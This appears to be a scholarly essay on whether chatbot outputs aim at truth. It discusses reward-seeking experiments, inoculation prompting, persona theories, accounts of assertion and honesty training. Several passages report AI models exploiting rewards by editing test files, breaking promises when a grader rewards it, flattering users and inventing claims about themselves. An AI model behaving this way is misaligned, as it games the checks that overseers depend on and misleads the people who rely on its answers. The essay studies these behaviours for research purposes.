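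They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the exploiting version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. These figures cover only one style feature, on short Python problems. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the increase suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

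The method has important limits. The evidence that the gap grew between checkpoints comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. A gap of zero could mean that the model is not reward-seeking, or that it failed to recall the documents at the right moment. The documents might also have unintended effects on a model. Uneven documents could make the grader seem more persuasive than the other party, but that wouldn't explain why the gap grew. The researchers found that several other explanations, including that later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents, did not adequately account for the growth. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

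The o3 results challenge the determination thesis, because the early and late checkpoints came from the same training run but differed in how far they pursued approval. A defender can reply that the late checkpoint had received more rewards, or that the thesis applies only to finished models. The second reply is awkward because developers choose when to stop training, so the objective alone doesn't determine which checkpoint counts as the finished model.

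*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), gives an example that used no invented documents. A late checkpoint of the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers.

### The same answers under different instructions

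When training data fits several goals, a different instruction is sometimes enough to favour one of them, without new examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on exchanges in which a user proposes a solution to an arithmetic problem and the model praises the user, agrees and works through the steps. The user was always right, so agreeing with the user and agreeing with correct solutions called for the same responses. Ordinary training on these exchanges taught the model to agree with wrong solutions too. When the researchers kept the same responses but added a statement to each training prompt that the user was correct, the model usually endorsed fewer wrong solutions when later prompted without the statement.

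In *inoculation prompting*, developers request or justify an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted. The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

In a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The toy network that predicted "blind" shows how this could work, since the slope of its loss was *p* − 1 when the word appeared. If a model gives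 a Spanish answer a probability of 1 per cent, the slope is −0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 90 per cent, the slope is −0.10, and the push towards Spanish is about a tenth as strong.

In both studies, models with the same loss formula and the same target responses behaved differently after training, which is more evidence against the narrow determination thesis. The results are again consistent with the wide version, because the instructions are part of the training data.

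These experiments used fixed responses. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so an instruction to misbehave can produce more misbehaviour for training to reward. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that such prompts led models to try out risky advice earlier in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the prompts only partially protected against reward exploitation in reinforcement learning. It also cites work that attributes some of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. That effect can't explain all of the benefit, since Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse.

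The unwanted behaviour can also come back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, inoculated models while training them on bad examples, including a set of obvious lies. The models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. Training on responses the model had written itself reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in response to certain cues.

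### Characters that aim at truth

If one network can produce several personas, it may be a mistake to ask what the network pursues. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. Its prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as such a character plausibly would. They build on "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous Janus, who describes the model as a simulator and the characters as its *simulacra*.

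They illustrate the idea with twenty questions. You ask a chatbot to think of an object, ask it yes-or-no questions, and then ask what the object was. If it generates that last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one. In their view, the chatbot likewise never settles on a single character, but maintains a range of characters that the conversation narrows.

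*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that a chatbot can neither lie nor assert a falsehood in good faith, because there is no speaker with beliefs behind the parts it plays. Suppose developers froze a model's weights before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked who the champions are, it says France, as a well-informed person would have said in 2018. The answer resembles an honest mistake, but on this account the model is playing its part well. The paper focuses on models before reinforcement learning, so it leaves open whether later training gives the system a goal of its own. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows that playing a part could come closer to having the corresponding attitudes, for example if an agent had a longer life and a lasting memory.

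Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that internal features active when a model reads about a sycophantic or secretive person also make the Assistant sycophantic or secretive when researchers inject them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. The persona selection proposal also accounts for some odd falsehoods. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer, something a human shopkeeper might say.

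Inoculation fits well with Marks and colleagues' account, in which each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model gives a 1 per cent probability to the Assistant being careless about facts. A careless assistant would answer "Bats are blind" half the time, and a careful one 1 per cent of the time. Training on that answer should raise the probability of carelessness to about 34 per cent. But if the user had asked for a popular myth about bats, both would be equally likely to give that answer, so the probability would stay at 1 per cent.

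Even if the Assistant is a character who tries to tell the truth, the model's outputs do not obviously aim at truth. A novelist can give a sincere zoologist the line "Bats are blind". The zoologist has tried and failed to say something true, but the novelist may have written exactly the right sentence for the novel. A pretrained network that continues the novel may likewise produce the right sentence even though it is false.

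A character's aim is also an aim of the network's output only if it helps explain what the network produces both inside and outside the story. The network would need an internal state that represents what is true, and the Assistant's answers would have to follow that state even when another answer would be more pleasing or more typical of the text so far. If so, it would hardly matter that the Assistant began as a character, just as someone who takes on the role of an honest person and never departs from it, whatever the consequences, is an honest person.

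Marks and colleagues describe two views of what lies behind the Assistant. One compares the network to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that wears a friendly mask and plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. If this is right, a truthful answer serves some other goal. The other view compares the network to an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In that case, only the Assistant's goals could guide the output, so if the Assistant pursues truth, the output aims at truth. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for.

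The experiments on reward-seeking don't settle this either. The late o3 checkpoint may have had a goal separate from the Assistant character's, or the Assistant character may itself have cared about scoring well. In one transcript, the model reasoned that as ChatGPT it had to produce code that would score well with graders. That seems to fit the second possibility, but Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript as an illustration, and they warn that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't match its final action.

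The determination thesis assumes that all of a model's outputs share an aim. If the aim comes from a character, it may change with the character, and the same model could pursue truth in one conversation and approval in another. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. A model might tell zoo visitors the truth about bats because it pursues truth, but still falsify a report to a regulator if the setting resembles the tasks on which it learned to please a grader.

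## Functions from language, designers and users, and the conditions for assertion

A zoo sign that reads "Bats are blind" fails to serve its purpose because bats can see, even though the sign has no training history and plays no character. The standard it fails to meet comes partly from English, in which people use sentences of that form to say how things are, and partly from the zoo, which put up the sign to inform visitors. A chatbot's answers are also sentences that an organisation presents to readers, so language and people may give them an aim that training did not.

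### What plain statements are for

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, derives the functions of language from the way people copy words and sentence patterns from each other. Speakers keep using a pattern because it often enough has the effect they want on hearers, who keep responding in the usual way because they often enough benefit. The usual response to an indicative sentence, such as "Bats can see", is to believe it. Hearers would stop believing such sentences if too few were true, and nobody could learn a language in which too many statements were false. Millikan therefore holds that typical indicative sentences have the function of producing *true* beliefs in hearers.

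As with the beavers' tail slaps, how much falsehood the pattern can survive depends on what errors cost. Suppose a hearer gains *g* from a true belief and loses *c* from a false one, and a fraction *p* of statements are true. Believing what people say pays on average if

$$pg > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

If a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good, more than half of all statements need to be true. If it does four times as much harm, more than 80 per cent need to be true.

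A speaker can use the pattern for some other purpose, as when someone lies about bats to produce a false belief. Millikan describes the sentence's public function and the speaker's own purpose as two layers that can conflict. When a lie works, it achieves the speaker's purpose, but the sentence doesn't perform its public function.

### Inheriting a meaning

A language model learns its words from text by people who used them in these ways, and Grindrod argues that this dependence on an existing language can make the model's outputs meaningful. Other philosophers have asked whether a model's internal states have the kind of content that thoughts have, and Grindrod doubts that they do. But a speaker can use a word with its ordinary meaning while knowing almost nothing about what it stands for. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and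 thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta. That person can still report that people were talking about Botticelli, and the report is about the painter.

Grindrod applies Millikan's theory of linguistic meaning and Gareth Evans's account of names to language models. On Evans's account, a model can use a name that people have established, but it cannot be one of the speakers whose dealings with the name's bearer sustain the practice of using it. An ant whose trail happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned" is in a worse position, because it didn't get the words from a language.

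*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false but denies that its names inherit their reference from the training text. It argues that internet posts are only data to a model about which words follow which, just as a shelf of philosophy books is only data to someone counting how often "and" occurs. On its account, the sentences have truth values because the designers built the system to give true answers. The comparison with counting is weak, though, because counting "and" doesn't involve reusing the word, whereas a model that learned "Einstein" from people's posts goes on to use it in sentences much like theirs.

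In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye raise the deeper objection that a language does not by itself settle what a sentence means on a given occasion. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning of "bat". If Sita were only repeating a remark she had overheard, the first speaker's intention could fix the meaning instead, but people seldom use ambiguous words in that way. Which dialect a speaker is using also depends on intention, since "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think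 that models lack such intentions and that their outputs therefore only seem meaningful, though readers can still get true beliefs from them.

Sita's case shows that something about the speaker matters, but it may not have to be a full intention. Suppose a chatbot that can process photographs mistakes the sports bat for an animal and writes, "A bat is stuck in the window. It probably flew in at dusk." This seems false in the same way as Sita's remark. A plausible reason is that some internal state of the chatbot distinguishes animals from sports equipment and affects its choice of words. Grindrod explains that modern language models represent "bank" differently depending on whether the surrounding text is about rivers or money. If such a state can select one of the meanings that English already offers, it plays the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye assign to an intention.

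### Inheriting an aim

Grindrod sets aside which speech acts a model performs, so the argument concerns only meaning. But on Millikan's theory, meaning and aim are hard to separate, because anything with content also has a function, such as describing or directing. If "Bats are blind" inherits its meaning in this way, it also inherits the function of giving its reader a true belief. Since bats can see, the sentence then fails at that function, even if it comes from a pretrained model that has predicted the text perfectly.

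This inherited aim is real but too widespread to explain much. The same sentence has the same public function when a chatbot puts it in a ghost story, where nobody minds that it is false, and when the chatbot uses it to answer a zoo visitor's question, where its falsity matters. The sentence pattern therefore cannot explain why falsity matters in one case and not the other. In human speech, the speaker's purpose usually explains the difference.

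The inherited aim also makes the *determination thesis* true in an uninteresting way. Two models would produce indicative sentences with the same public function whether they were trained on the same objective or on different ones.

### What people use a model for

What counts as an error can depend on how somebody uses the words. Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same grocery list can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake in the first case, and the list is wrong in the second.

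*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* bases the functions of AI systems on use of this kind. A system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a zoo deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. It can have a function even if nobody knows it exists, like the minerals in Roman concrete.

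The paper sets three requirements for functions that are to give internal states their content:

- *Normativity*: a component must be able to malfunction, and not merely to play a different role.
- *Misrepresentation*: a state that is supposed to carry information about bats must be able to get bats wrong.
- *Explanatory relevance*: the functions must be the ones that matter to researchers who study a network's workings in order to predict its failures and repair them.

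It grants that selected functions meet the first two requirements but argues that only deployment functions meet the third. Researchers who look inside a network mostly want to know how its parts help with the tasks people use it for now, which may not be the tasks that shaped those parts.

It is less clear that deployment functions meet the first two. On the paper's definition, a component has a function if it contributes to the system's function, and a failing component doesn't contribute. The paper therefore describes malfunction as a component's failure to make its *characteristic* contribution, which explains an occasional lapse. But suppose a state in the zoo's chatbot has represented bats as blind ever since training and has never helped it answer anything correctly. That state has no characteristic contribution that it could fail to make. A defender could reasonably answer that it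 belongs to a larger mechanism for storing facts about animals, which usually does help. But then whether the state malfunctions depends on how one divides up the network.

The definition also lets any use of a system give it a function. A pupil who studies zoology with a ghost-story program would give it the function of teaching zoology, and its stories would then count as failures. It seems better to count only uses that the system's providers have invited.

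Even with that restriction, deployment functions refute the determination thesis if they count as the outputs' own functions. Imagine two companies whose models have the same training and weights. One company uses its model to answer questions at a zoo's information desk, and the other uses its model to tell ghost stories. If both models output the false sentence "Bats are blind", its falsity makes the first output fail at its function, but not the second. A defender of the thesis might reply that these functions belong to the companies' services and not to the outputs. But the painted sign also gets its function from the zoo, and it would be strange to conclude that a false sign hasn't failed at anything.

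### A flatterer at the information desk

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on users' immediate approval, which selects for pleasing claims whether or not they are true. A zoo then deploys the model to answer factual questions. A visitor says she has always felt sorry for bats because they are blind, and asks whether she is right. The table classifies two possible answers according to each kind of function.

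| Source of the function | "Yes, bats are blind" | "No, bats can see" |
|---|---|---|
| Training on immediate approval | succeeds | fails if it disappoints her |
| The indicative sentence pattern | fails | succeeds if she believes it |
| The zoo's deployment | fails | succeeds |

These verdicts are compatible, because one thing can have several functions. A waiter's recommendation can sell the fish and still be bad advice. The model's training explains why it agreed with the visitor, and suggests that it will agree with the next person who believes a myth, while the zoo's purpose explains why agreeing was a mistake. Anyone who wants to predict how this chatbot will fail therefore needs to know what its training rewarded, which weakens the claim that only deployment functions suit the researchers' interests.

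The theories do conflict over what internal states mean. Suppose the network has a state that becomes active when the user seems to believe a claim, and that this state makes the model agree. Training kept the state because it registered what users believed, so on a selection-based theory it means roughly "the user believes this", which is true in the visitor's case. If visitors are right nine times out of ten, agreeing with them usually produces a true answer, and the state helps the chatbot do its job at the zoo by carrying information about what is true. On the deployment account it could therefore mean "this is so", which is false in the visitor's case.

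One might reply that the state has both contents. Millikan allows this for a hen's food call, which means both that there is food and that the chicks should come. But only the first content can be true or false, so the call can't be true and false at once.

The selection-based reading seems better in this case. If a theatre took over the chatbot to improvise comedy, the state's meaning would change according to the deployment account, even though the network had not changed and the state still registered users' beliefs. What people deploy a model to do is a sensible standard for what it tells them, but a poorer guide to what its internal states represent.

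### A number that is supposed to be about someone

A similar choice arises for a system that outputs only a number. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that Lucie applies for a mortgage and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is too low. Its programmers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of *her* creditworthiness.

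The answer has to include an account of how a system can apply a property to a thing, which philosophers call *predication*. A slip of paper with "Lucie" and "high risk" on it might be a claim about Lucie or just two entries from different lists. On one view, predication is an act that a thinker performs. Cappelen and Dever want an account that doesn't assume human psychology, and propose that a state's *teleofunctional role*, or what it is there to do, makes it a predication.

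Such an account still needs to specify which function matters. Lucie wonders whether SmartCredit lowered her score because she follows fans of French film on Twitter. Suppose it did, because the old assessors distrusted such people, even though they repay their loans as reliably as anyone else. Her score of 550 is then correct as a match for what an assessor would have said, but wrong as an estimate of whether she will repay, which is what the bank wants.

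A speaker can also predicate something without asserting it. Someone who says "If bats are blind, they must hunt by sound" predicates blindness of bats without asserting that they are blind.

### Two requirements for assertion

Critics of chatbots often assume that chatbots assert things. DeVilling, for example, considers a model that produces "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar, and uses J. L. Austin's distinctions to separate three acts. The model utters a sentence, asserts that the meeting is at three, and gets the user to rely on this. DeVilling objects that whoever asserts something claims to be in a position to know it, and the model is not in that position.

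In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) deny that current models can assert anything. They set two requirements for assertion. The system must produce outputs with *descriptive functions*, such as the function of being true or informative. It must also be open to sanction by the agents it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. In their view, a purely pretrained model fails the first requirement, since its outputs may have only the function of being statistically probable. A model fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may meet the first requirement but still fails the second.

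Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on being open to sanction:

1. The speaker's audience keeps track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that the audience does this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, because users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some may meet the second, because human feedback shapes their behaviour according to how credible raters find them. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third because they have no interests that losing credibility could harm. To have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about features of itself or its surroundings.

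Their argument for the third condition uses a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but when it reads 30 degrees it doesn't seem to assert that the temperature is 30 degrees, and nobody can sanction it for being wrong.

### Whether training is a sanction

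When a rater marks down a false answer, training changes the weights to make that answer less likely. If that counts as a sanction, fine-tuned models meet the second requirement. But pressing the thermometer's button also leads to an adjustment that makes errors rarer, and recalibrating a thermometer doesn't harm it. If every correction were a sanction, the image classifier AlexNet would have been sanctioned each time training corrected a wrong label, and its labels would come close to counting as assertions.

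Who does the sanctioning is also a problem. During fine-tuning, the model interacts with raters. After its release with fixed weights, a user who catches a mistake can stop trusting the model, but her distrust doesn't change the weights. If the company later trains on her complaint, that changes a new version. Within the conversation, the model can withdraw its answer and apologise, which is a response to correction but not obviously a penalty. A person, by contrast, has to live with a reputation for lying, and that prospect gives people a reason to be careful beforehand.

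Reward-seeking models are a harder case. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a model from a late stage of a training run kept or broke its promises largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. If such a model cares about the grader's approval, a low score frustrates something it wants, whatever happens to its weights afterwards. That might satisfy Butlin and Viebahn's third condition. But a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about a grader without the model caring about anything in the sense that condition requires. A grader's approval also differs from credibility with the people who rely on the answers, since a grader that preferred finished tasks to honest reports would penalise a model for telling the truth.

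Training therefore isn't a sanction in itself, though it might produce a system that people could sanction. A chatbot that people can't sanction can still produce outputs that aim at truth. Nobody can sanction the zoo's painted sign either, yet the sign fails if it is false. Any output with a descriptive function fails if it is false, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that fine-tuned models may produce such outputs.

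### Asserting in part, or in pretence

Williams and Bayne find it unsatisfactory just to deny that chatbots assert. Chatbots switch between what look like different speech acts, such as warnings, questions and stories, and people worry about false sentences in some of these but not in others. Chatbots also defend their claims, give reasons for them and take them back when challenged, as human speakers do. But Williams and Bayne don't regard chatbots as full asserters either.

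Williams and Bayne draw their solution from child development. A toddler whose parent asks what she did today may answer "Zoo!" She may have only a confused idea of what a zoo is and little grasp of what her parent knows, and losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-asserter*, who has some of the features of an asserter or has them only to some degree. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mixture of features. Chatbots may partly understand "red", as blind people can, and may have internal states somewhat like beliefs and even something like intentions. Todd and colleagues found states in language models that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering these states.

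This view conflicts with a remark by Mitchell Green and Jan Michel that asserting and promising are not matters of degree. The toddler example makes the gradual view more plausible, since it is hard to believe that a child makes her first real assertion on one particular day. Williams and Bayne can also explain why a thermometer doesn't assert, since it cannot defend its readings or switch to telling a story. But adults correct a toddler partly because she will soon be answerable for what she says, and a chatbot with fixed weights is not developing in that way. Butlin and Viebahn could stress this difference, which the comparison with children leaves out.

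In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that the outputs of existing chatbots are literally meaningless and explains their usefulness by make-believe. People pretend that the chatbot is a character who speaks their language, and pretence can teach them about the real world. For example, someone who is told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something, even if nobody told them anything.

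On Mallory's account, a chatbot's "Bats are blind" is a false statement only within the game. But a visitor who plays the game to learn about bats will be misinformed, so the output has still failed her, as a misleading map would. A fictionalist can therefore accept that outputs get a function from their use, while denying that they are literally true or false. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory recognises no deep difference between chatbots and calculators, except that chatbots are better props. They also point out that if all scientific models involve make-believe of this kind, as Mallory suggests, the contrast between literal and fictional speakers starts to disappear.

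### Respect, standing and responsibility

Other philosophers replace the sanction requirement with a different condition. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, holds that in paradigm cases of assertion, speakers care about getting it right for their listener. This care is a form of respect, and anyone who receives it in a joint activity ought to return it. Almotahari argues that we don't owe language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and without the capacity for it they can't assert. The inference is valid, but the premise that we don't owe models this respect needs independent support, because someone who thought a model did take users' goals into account would see that as a reason to reconsider what we owe it.

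*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates the answer outside the model. On its account, a system has a place in a normative practice because people give it that standing when they keep track of who has committed to what, not because it has a particular capacity. This fits the way users hold a chatbot to its earlier answers. On this view, facts about consciousness or interests, on which Butlin and Viebahn's verdict depends, wouldn't decide the matter.

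A more conservative option is that someone else asserts things *through* the chatbot. Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, since no person decides what it will output. They also discuss Butlin and Viebahn's dilemma for the proposal. If the chatbot only passes on a message, like someone reading from a script, the proposal leaves out how much the chatbot contributes. If it has the freedom of a spokesperson, it makes its own claims about what whoever it speaks for thinks, and we still have to explain whether a chatbot can assert things itself.

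*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also argues that proxies leave some speech with no one responsible for it, and that the chatbot itself seems the best candidate. It concludes that either chatbots don't speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The gap is smaller where an organisation takes responsibility for the answers. Green and Michel describe a police department that implicitly endorses whatever its AI system writes when issuing traffic fines. A zoo that puts a chatbot at its information desk could take on the same responsibility, and the visitor could then complain to the zoo about a false answer as she could about a false sign.

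## What follows for training models to be honest

A zoo that takes responsibility for its chatbot's answers has a reason to want an honest model, even if visitors would sometimes prefer other answers. How developers should train such a model depends on what determines the aim of its statements.

If selection during training fixes what a model's assertions aim at, then making them aim at truth requires a reward that favors true answers even when raters prefer false ones. Developers therefore need questions that raters get wrong but that the developers can check in some other way. To select for honesty instead, they would have to reward answers that agree with the model's own representations. This reward conflicts with a reward for truth wherever those representations are false.

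Someone who thinks internal representations matter most will put less weight on teaching the model facts. The shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit* apparently still had accurate information about the products after fine-tuning made its sales talk unreliable. In such a case, the task is to make what the model says depend on what it already represents.

If a model can learn goals that differ from what training rewards, a good score on an honesty test doesn't show that the model aims to be honest. The late o3 checkpoint in the contrastive-belief experiment kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke them otherwise. Developers therefore also need tests that a truth-seeking model and an approval-seeking model would answer differently.

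### Errors from a corpus without errors

A model should still produce falsehoods even if every falsehood is removed from its training corpus, which would be the simplest way to make truth matter in pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this by relating generating statements to the easier task of classifying them.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements in some domain and *E* the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a statement when it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. If err<sub>class</sub> is the fraction of the test that it gets wrong, the probability that it generates an error is

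$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because if the two totals differed, rescaling the model's probabilities for those statements would lower the loss.

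Suppose the model has seen nothing about a certain zookeeper's birthday. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model accepts none of them. It therefore misclassifies the true date, which makes up half the test, so err<sub>class</sub> is 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, *δ* is 0. The formula gives a minimum rate of 99.7 per cent for generating a wrong date, which is also the model's actual rate.

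For facts that follow no pattern, the share that appears only once in the training data gives a rough estimate of how many a model will get wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

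A model can avoid all such errors by answering only a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to the rest. It would then be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so pretraining discourages this solution but doesn't rule it out.

The result limits what developers can expect from training a model on text designed to be true, which Hofweber and colleagues suggested as an alternative to fine-tuning. Editors can select against a falsehood by deleting it, but they never deleted a wrong date for this zookeeper's birthday. The loss favours spreading probability over all the dates, so a model that produces a wrong date is still doing what pretraining selected for.

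### When an answer is worth giving

Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing instead. They award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's confidence in an answer is 0.6, its expected score for giving that answer is 0.6 points, and even at a confidence of 0.01, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so the tests can shape a model even if no one trains it on them.

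The alternative is to subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. If the model's confidence is *c*, answering has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,L$$

This is above 0 when *c*/(1 − *c*) is greater than *L*. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the grader should therefore set

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say it doesn't know. With a confidence of 0.8 it expects 0.2 points and should answer. With this penalty, the model has the same stakes as a hearer who loses three times as much from a false belief as they gain from a true one.

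Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, as some human exams do. In the 2026 version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they test how scoring affects the case for a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Four models from late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows the results before and after the remedy when the questions mentioned no penalty. The percentages of wrong answers follow from the two scores the paper reports.

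| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looks only at the percentage of correct answers would reject the remedy for all four models, although it removed between a third and two thirds of their errors. Stating the scoring rule made the models abstain more as the penalties rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

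Developers can also put such a rule into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly cut the number of wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

A reward that penalises wrong answers gives a model a reason to use its own uncertainty, which right-or-wrong grading does not. But to maximise its expected score, the model has to use its confidence about what the grader will mark right. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that bats can see and 95 per cent sure that the answer key says they are blind. If an answer marked right earns 1 point and one marked wrong loses 3, "Bats are blind" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8, and "Bats can see" has one of −2.8. The penalty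 therefore directs a model's answers towards the truth only as far as the answer key is right.

In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues train a model in two separate stages. The first teaches it to express the confidence implied by the consistency of its answers, and the second calibrates that confidence. A model that repeats the folklore about bats every time would learn in the first stage to say that it is sure, which is honest. Only the second stage could teach it that its certainty about such questions is misplaced.

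### Knowledge that a model stops expressing

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that ordinary fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's ability to tell what it knows. If so, training for honesty is much easier than it would be if that ability were lost. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions, it became much more likely to make up answers to unanswerable questions. Its honesty recovered substantially after 60 steps of training on examples that admit ignorance, which seems too few to rebuild a lost ability.

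Probes gave more direct evidence. A linear probe trained on the original model's activations could separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and without retraining it still worked on the fine-tuned model. As in the Othello experiment, a probe's success alone doesn't prove that the network uses the information. The quick recovery makes it more plausible that the network does, though 60 steps might also be enough to teach a habit of refusing odd questions.

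Shi and colleagues then tried to repair the model by restoring a small part of it. They estimated how much each neuron matters to honesty, *s*<sub>hon</sub>, and to the new task, *s*<sub>task</sub>, from the average squared slope of the loss, and ranked the neurons by

$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \ln\frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets a ranking score of about 5.5, while one that scores 4 for both gets 0. The researchers took the highest-ranked neurons in the layers that fine-tuning had changed most, restored their earlier values and made a small correction to fit them to the rest of the network. Across their experiments, this recovered 33.25 per cent of the lost honesty. In one case, the model's *F1* score for recognising questions about things that don't exist rose from 35 to 72 out of 100, while its accuracy on the new task fell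 only from 30.65 to 30.30 per cent. *F1* is high only if the model catches most of the unanswerable questions and seldom rejects answerable ones.

These models had lost honesty as a side effect, but developers sometimes train models to withhold what they know. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts. They counted a fact as uncovered if, across ten answers, a model stated it more often than it contradicted it.

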